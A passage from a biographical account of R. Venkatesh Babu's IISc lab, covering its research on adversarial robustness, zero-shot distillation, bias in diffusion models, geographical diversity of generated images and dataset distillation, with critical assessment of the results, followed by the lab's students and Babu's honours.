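Sravanti Addepalli, who shared first authorship of the NeurIPS paper with Gaurang Sriramanan, continued working on robustness for her doctorate. The 2020 paper had identified a shortage of training data as the main obstacle for multi-step methods. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), she, Samyak Jain and Babu tried to get more from the same images by training on altered copies. She held a Google PhD Fellowship and later moved to Google DeepMind.

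### Warnings in public

Babu began to speak publicly about these weaknesses in 2018. The Vision and AI Lab's list of press coverage includes an Economic Times article on the research from 5 October that year, headlined "Artificial Intelligence-driven machines can be fooled, warn IISc researchers". IISc's *From Expert to Amateur*, a summary of the 2018 paper for general readers, argued that people need to understand neural networks better before using them for critical decisions, such as in autonomous driving. IIITDM Jabalpur's *Invited Speakers* lists a 2018 talk by Babu on the robustness of deep networks. At IISc's AI Day in 2019, he spoke on the "Vulnerability of Deep Networks". His abstract, in MALL Lab's *Talk Details*, says that deep models match people on many tasks, but that small, structured noise can drastically change their predictions.

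He was more specific in February 2020, in Deccan Herald's *City scientists develop method to protect image recognition systems*. In his example, a network took a photograph of a hummingbird for a gibbon after his team added noise to it. He said a network could misread a satellite image of an enemy airfield in the same way. The newspaper added that attackers could cause accidents by compromising the systems that read street signs for autonomous vehicles. Babu compared his team's attacks to writing computer viruses to test antivirus software, and called the approach "build-and-attack". He also said that India lagged behind other countries. Of about 1,000 papers published worldwide on adversarial attacks, the article attributed some 30% to China and fewer than 20 papers to India.

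The lab's experiments support the general warning better than the particular examples. The researchers added perturbations digitally to benchmark images, mostly photographs of everyday objects, and in the strongest attacks they had full access to the network. Sriramanan and colleagues noted that an attacker rarely has such access, because companies often keep the weights confidential. The papers from 2018 to 2020 include no satellite images of airfields and no road signs filmed from a moving car. A test on street photographs came closest to driving and showed large errors in estimated distance, but the researchers again altered only the image files. A real attacker would need a perturbation that still worked when seen through a camera, at varying distances and in varying light. Others had shown by then that some perturbations survive being photographed, so the danger was plausible, but the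 lab had not measured it.

### Teaching one network from another

Mopuri's work on universal perturbations had shown that a trained network retains much information about its training images. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks* (2019) used that information more constructively. Gaurav Kumar Nayak, Mopuri and Vaisakh Shaj were joint first authors, with Babu and Anirban Chakraborty, another member of CDS, as co-authors.

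Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. These outputs, called soft labels, give a probability for every class. The student can learn from a label of 80% cat, 15% dog and almost 0% truck that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Distillation normally needs the teacher's training images or similar ones. Hospitals and companies may be willing to release a trained network but not the patient scans or private photographs it was trained on.

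The researchers' solution was to have the teacher's own weights supply the training set:

1. They estimated how similar the teacher considers each pair of classes. Its last layer has a set of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, which acts as a template for that class, and the similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their templates, $w_i^{\top}w_j / (\lVert w_i\rVert \lVert w_j\rVert)$.
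2. They drew thousands of random soft labels that respect these similarities, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating sets of probabilities that add up to one. A label for "cat" would often include some "dog" but seldom much "truck".
3. For each soft label, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the teacher's output matched the label. They named the results data impressions.
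4. They trained the student to match the teacher on the data impressions.

Most data impressions look nothing like photographs, though a few contain a recognisable bird or car. They were much better for training than the group's earlier "class impressions", which were designed for complete certainty about a single class and so gave the student model no information about how the classes relate.

| Test set | Teacher | Student, distilled with real images | Student, distilled with data impressions |
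|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.34% | 99.25% | 98.77% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.84% | 89.66% | 79.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 83.03% | 80.08% | 69.56% |

Nayak and colleagues called these results competitive, which is fair for the digits. For clothing and objects the student lost about ten points, and all three tests use tiny images in only ten classes. On the digits, their method did far better than an earlier one that used records of the teacher's activity on its training data (92.47%) and another that used 200 real images (86.70%). *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020) expressed doubt that the approach would be practical for text, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can and a language model may have to choose among a very large number of outputs.

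Jogendra Nath Kundu, another doctoral student, worked on adapting networks trained on computer-generated scenes to real photographs. These scenes come with perfect labels, because the program that draws a street can also output the distance to every wall, but networks trained on them do badly on real images, where light and texture differ. *AdaDepth* (2018), by Kundu, Babu and colleagues, adapts a distance-estimating network to real scenes without any real distance measurements. A second network is trained to tell synthetic images from real ones by the first network's internal features, and the first learns to produce features that make the two indistinguishable. This training can also destroy information about the scene, so the method adds a constraint to preserve it. Kundu's later work, including *Universal Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2020), removed the need to keep the original training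 images during adaptation. As with distillation, this matters because the organisation adapting a network often has no right to the data on which someone else trained it.

K. Ram Prabhakar worked on high-dynamic-range imaging, which combines photographs taken at different exposures to show detail in both the bright and the dark parts of a scene. Because there is usually no perfect picture to use as the correct answer in training, *DeepFuse* (Prabhakar, Srikar and Babu, 2017) trained a CNN with a quality measure that needs no such reference, an approach similar to Babu's work on JPEG images in Trondheim. Prabhakar then worked on ghosting, in which a person who moves between exposures appears in the combined picture as a faint double. *Labeled from Unlabeled* (2021), by Prabhakar, Babu and colleagues, reduces the number of labelled examples a network needs to correct ghosting.

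## Generative models, bias and leadership of the department, 2023 to 2026

Most of the networks in the lab's earlier work take in an image and return a label, a count or a map. Since about 2023 many of its papers have dealt with networks that produce images, mainly diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To train one, researchers mix a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

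$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so $x_t$ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to remove a little of it. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a written description, called a prompt.

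### Choosing the mix of faces

A diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits generates mostly women and mostly white people, as the portraits do. Balancing the training data would not fully solve the problem, because earlier researchers had found that diffusion models can amplify racial bias even when trained on balanced data. IISc also says that, in practice, nobody can identify every bias in a huge collection of images beforehand.

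In *Balancing Act*, their CVPR 2024 paper, Rishubh Parihar, Abhijnya Bhat and colleagues at IISc therefore left the model's weights alone and steered it during generation. They found that the obvious method, choosing in advance which pictures should show men and pushing each of those towards "male" with a classifier, worked cleanly only for faces near the classifier's dividing line. Faces far from the line came out distorted, because some already have strongly female features by the time a picture is clear enough to classify.

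Their method, Distribution Guidance, sets a target for the whole batch instead:

1. The user chooses a mix, $p_{\text{ref}}$, such as half women and half men.
2. The model removes noise from about 100 images together. At each step, the method reads the output $h$ of the network's narrow middle layer for every image.
3. A small linear classifier uses $h$ to estimate the probability that each image belongs to each group. Combining these over the batch gives the current mix, $\hat{p}$.
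4. The method measures the distance $\mathcal{L}$ between the two mixes and adjusts the middle layer to reduce it: $\tilde{h} = h - \gamma\,\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(\hat{p}, p_{\text{ref}})$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push.
5. The rest of the network predicts the noise from $\tilde{h}$, and the next step begins.

The procedure does not specify which faces must change. Most of the faces that change are near the dividing line, because they need the least adjustment. The classifier needs only about 2,000 labelled images, and guidance through an ordinary image classifier took seven times as long as guidance through this one.

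The researchers generated 10,000 faces for each attribute and measured the gap between the resulting mix and an even split.

| Attribute | No guidance | Guiding each image separately | Distribution Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.178 | 0.113 | 0.049 |
| Race | 0.334 | 0.184 | 0.113 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.251 | 0.118 | 0.014 |

The scores for different targets are consistent with each other if each measures the gap between one group's share and its target. On that reading, the share of women fell from about 68% to 55%, and the share of white faces from about 83% to 61%. The method did worse on targets far from the model's usual output, missing by 0.168 with a target of 20% women and by 0.325 with a target of 10% white faces. The paper's statement that the images closely follow such targets is therefore too strong.

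On Stable Diffusion, the gap for the prompt "a photo of a doctor" fell from 0.355 to 0.015. For firefighters it fell from 0.235 to 0.093, but an earlier method that edits the prompt reached 0.036. Guiding each image separately did almost as well on both prompts, so the evidence for guiding whole batches comes mainly from the face model.

An existing classifier labelled the training faces for that model and also scored the results, so the scores would not reveal the classifier's mistakes. It sorted people into two genders and, in the main experiments, two races. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate classifiers.

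They also tried the generated faces as training data. A race classifier trained on 10,000 white faces and 1,000 Black faces correctly classified 70.29% of Black men and 99.93% of white men. Adding 9,000 generated Black faces raised its accuracy to 90.72% for Black men and lowered it to 97.68% for white men.

*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) developed this use further. Abhipsa Basu, who also co-wrote *Balancing Act*, and her colleagues worked with image collections in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label, such as waterbirds almost always photographed over water. They fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion on clusters of similar pictures from each group, then generated equal numbers of images for every group. They trained a classifier on the generated images and retrained only its last layer on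 the real ones, because retraining the whole network could have brought the bias back.

On the ordinary bird collection, the method reached 88.1% accuracy on the group that the classifier handles worst, below the 91.4% of Group-DRO, a standard technique that concentrates training on that group. When 99.9% of the training pictures followed the usual pattern, Group-DRO fell to 23.5% and the new method only to 84.2%. The new method did worse on a set of faces sorted by gender and age. The tuned models scored below untuned Stable Diffusion in the extreme case, and many of the generated faces were irrelevant.

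### How a model pictures a country

Basu has also studied geographical bias. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), which she wrote with Babu and Danish Pruthi of IISc, examined how well these models represent different countries. *GeoDiv* (2026), which appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, looked at the variety of pictures a model produces for each country. Basu and Mohana Singh were joint first authors, and their co-authors included Babu and, from the University of Mannheim, Shashank Agnihotri and Margret Keuper.

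The team used prompts such as "a photo of a car in Nigeria", which paired ten everyday subjects, including houses, dogs, stoves and plates of food, with 16 countries. They generated 250 pictures for each pairing with each of four models (FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion), 160,000 in all.

GeoDiv measures variety in four respects: the object's appearance, its background, the wealth shown and the object's state of repair. For the first two, language models draw up questions with possible answers, such as whether a roof is flat or sloped. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both text and images, then answers them for every picture. It also rates wealth and repair from 1 to 5. If a question has $n$ possible answers and $H$ is the entropy of the answers given, a measure of how evenly they are spread, the diversity score is

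$$D = \frac{e^{H}-1}{n-1}.$$

With four possible answers, a model scores 0 if it always produces the same one, 1/3 if it splits evenly between two, and 1 if it produces all four equally often.

The pictures showed strong national stereotypes. Those for India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for wealth, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Across the models, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 99% of Egyptian houses as built of stone. FLUX.1 showed nearly everything as polished and well kept, with an average repair rating of 4.73, but its pictures varied little. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest of the four, had the highest overall diversity.

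Incomes in Nigeria and Japan do differ, so a lower wealth rating for Nigeria is not necessarily an error. The narrow range of ratings is better evidence of a problem, and the researchers treated the full range from poor to rich as the ideal for every country. They also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs contributed by people in many countries. The real photographs scored higher than the generated pictures for variety in objects (0.60 against 0.44) and backgrounds (0.42 against 0.31), but only a little higher for variety in wealth, so a low score for wealth variety is weaker evidence about the models.

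The scores also depend on Gemini's judgement. Its answers matched people's on 86% of 240 test questions, and its wealth ratings correlated at 0.76 with those of people living in the countries concerned. But the team could not find raters in Nigeria or Turkey, so the wealth check did not cover one of the three worst-portrayed countries.

In July 2024, the Times of India reported on the Vision and AI Lab's method for reducing bias, according to the lab's press list. Babu spoke to newspapers in 2020 about the weaknesses of image classifiers, but he does not appear to have made a comparable public statement about generative AI or its regulation since 2023.

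### Testing the value of distilled images

Basu's training-set method adds generated images to real ones. In dataset distillation, researchers instead try to replace a large training set with a much smaller one, often synthetic, that trains a model nearly as well. They compare methods by training a new network on each small set and measuring its accuracy, assuming that higher accuracy means better images. But most large-scale methods also use soft labels from a teacher network trained on the full set, so the new network's accuracy may come from the teacher rather than the images. *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024), by Qin and colleagues, had already found that random real images with soft labels could match leading methods.

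Priyam Dey and Aditya Sahdev of the lab, as joint first authors, wrote *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) with Babu, Mopuri (his former doctoral student) and Sunny Bhati of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The paper tests how much the images matter under three kinds of labelling. A hard label gives only the name of the class. With fixed soft labels, the teacher labels each image once. With repeated soft labels, the training procedure keeps altering the images, for instance by mixing parts of two pictures, and the teacher labels every altered copy.

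The main tests used ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet was trained on. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on 50 images per class, about 4% of the collection.

| Training images | Hard labels | Fixed soft labels | Repeated soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L (synthetic) | 9.79% | 27.64% | 52.58% |
| D4M (made with a diffusion model) | 21.56% | 44.33% | 58.08% |
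| RDED (patches of real photographs) | 38.49% | 38.78% | 54.42% |
| Random real photographs | 28.52% | 48.49% | 58.10% |
| Real photographs chosen for difficulty | 38.06% | 48.76% | 59.16% |

With hard labels, the best and worst sets were almost 29 points apart. Repeated soft labels shrank the gap to under seven, and random photographs did as well as the best distilled set and came close to the 62.50% that the full dataset gave for the same amount of computation. Distillation kept an advantage at ten images per class, where the best method reached 34.16% and random photographs reached 28.82%.

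To test whether this held more widely, Dey and colleagues built image sets of varying difficulty, with 10 to 700 images per class. They trained networks on each set with four compute budgets, equal to 2 to 50 passes through the full collection. With repeated soft labels, accuracy depended mostly on the amount of computation. Beyond about ten images per class, neither the number of images nor their difficulty made much difference. The researchers add that the images must still resemble real ones.

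With fixed soft labels, adding images still helped, but selecting them carefully made little difference. This is partly because most images contributed about equally to what the network learned. An existing score estimates each image's contribution from the distance between the network's probabilities $p$ and the correct hard label, averaged over training. The researchers adapted it to soft labels by replacing the hard label with the teacher's probabilities $q$. The scores varied widely with hard labels but were close together with soft labels.

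The same thing happened on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection. With hard labels and ten images per class, the distillation method TM reached 20.11% accuracy and random photographs reached 6.88%. With fixed soft labels from a teacher model, they reached 26.11% and 26.07%.

TM chooses images so that a network training on them changes in much the same way as one training on the full data. To check whether it would work with larger networks, Dey and colleagues compared the quantity TM minimises with the actual error of networks trained on various sets. For ResNet-18, that quantity stayed at about 0.999 even though the errors varied widely, so minimising it could not identify a better set.

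They concluded that researchers should judge distilled images with hard labels, which reveal differences in quality, instead of repeated soft labels. They also proposed their own method, CA2D. It first trains a network on the full collection with the computation available for the final task, and finds the images whose scores are still fluctuating near the end of training. It then builds training pictures from patches of images at that level of difficulty. With hard labels and 50 images per class, CA2D reached 41.72%, compared with 38.49% for RDED. At 100 per class, it reached 46.32%, ahead of RDED's 44.36% but behind the 47.76% reached with real photographs chosen for difficulty. The paper therefore supports its criticism of existing tests better than its claim to have beaten every alternative.

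If a small set of ordinary pictures is enough when a teacher model labels them repeatedly, someone could also copy a company's model by sending it many altered versions of the same few pictures. Dey and colleagues raised this security risk but did not test it.

IISc reported that the paper was one of 15 finalists for the best paper award at CVPR 2026, out of 16,000 submissions. No published replies seem to dispute its results yet. *Hard Labels In!* (2025), published a few months earlier, also argues for a larger role for hard labels. It points out that stored soft labels often take up more space than the images, which defeats one purpose of making the set small.

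### Students and company links

Harsh Rangwani completed his doctorate in July 2024. His thesis, "Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data", won the 2025 dissertation award of IKDD, an Indian data science association. He is now a research scientist at Adobe Research in Bangalore. He, Babu and researchers at Adobe published a paper on composing objects from parts at CVPR 2025.

Basu joined the lab in January 2021 and Parihar in August 2021, both on the Prime Minister's Research Fellowship. Parihar's later papers are mostly about giving users finer control over generated images. *Compass Control* (2025) lets users set the direction each object faces, and *Kontinuous Kontext* (2026) lets them set how strongly the model applies an edit. He also worked with Sarvadevabhatla, the former student behind the sketching game, on scenes where one object partly hides another.

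Other students work on building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Badrinath Singhal, who joined in 2023 on a fellowship from Tata Consultancy Services, won a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship in 2025 for a proposal on this subject. His *AdaptiveSplat*, a paper for ECCV 2026, aims to use less detail on smooth surfaces than on complicated ones. Ankit Dhiman studies the same problem and also co-wrote *MirrorVerse* (2025), on getting diffusion models to draw reflections correctly. Harikrishna Metta joined in August 2025, with Babu and Sriram Ganapathy of Electrical Engineering as supervisors.

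Dhiman, who works for Samsung, is doing his doctorate through a programme for people employed outside IISc. According to the Vision and AI Lab, Sambit Ghosh of IBM joined on the same basis in January 2025. Companies also pay for research. The online retailer Meesho supported *Balancing Act*, and Google gave grants for GeoDiv and the distillation paper. The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre contributed to all three. GeoDiv used a Google model to judge four models, none of them Google's, though the team published its questions and code so that others can extend the test. VIDWAN lists two patent applications that Fujitsu and IISc filed in May 2022 for a machine learning method.

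### Chair, editor and honours

Babu became a professor in December 2020 through a fast-track promotion. On 1 January 2024 he succeeded Sashikumaar Ganesan, who had chaired CDS since 2018 (IISc, *CDS welcomes new Chair, Prof. Venkatesh Babu*, 2024). He was still chair in November 2026.

Babu also helps decide what his field publishes. He has been an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition* since 2019, of *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* since 2023 and of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* since 2024. He has been an area chair at every CVPR from 2022 to 2026, overseeing the review of a group of submissions and recommending which to accept. In India, he was general chair of the SPCOM conference in 2020, ICVGIP in 2024 and CVIP in 2025.

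He won the Government of Karnataka's Satish Dhawan Young Engineer Award for 2019. In 2020 he received SERB-STAR, a research award from India's Science and Engineering Research Board. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a Distinguished Member in 2024. He was elected to the Indian National Academy of Engineering in 2025 and formally joined that December. IISc's *Prof. Venkatesh Babu is awarded Prof. Rustum Choksi Award for Excellence* (2026) announced in March that he had won the institute's 2025 award for engineering research, and credited his students and collaborators.

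He is also a fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, India (NASI), probably elected in 2026. His own page did not mention the fellowship that June, but the lab's page did by November. In September, Jagran Josh's *IIT Kanpur Professor Nisanth Narayanan Nair Elected as Fellow of National Academy* (2026) reported on fellowships that begin on 1 January 2027. If Babu is in that group, his begins then too.

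Babu's profiles also cite two rankings. CSRankings counts papers at selected computer science conferences and divides the credit for each among its authors. INAE's profile, which Babu supplied, describes him as the top AI researcher in India on this measure for 2015 to 2025, with 76 papers and an adjusted count of 18.4, an average of about a quarter of the credit per paper. The ranking rewards steady output at those conferences, which gives professors with many productive students an advantage. It excludes journals and doesn't measure whether anyone used a paper or whether its results held up.

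The Stanford/Elsevier list, which has included Babu every year from 2020 to 2025, ranks researchers by citations instead. Its formula adjusts for co-authors and gives extra weight to papers on which a researcher is the sole, first or last author. Supervisors in computer science are often listed last, so this weighting can also reward running a successful lab. The formula counts a criticism or a passing mention the same as a citation from a researcher who built on the work.
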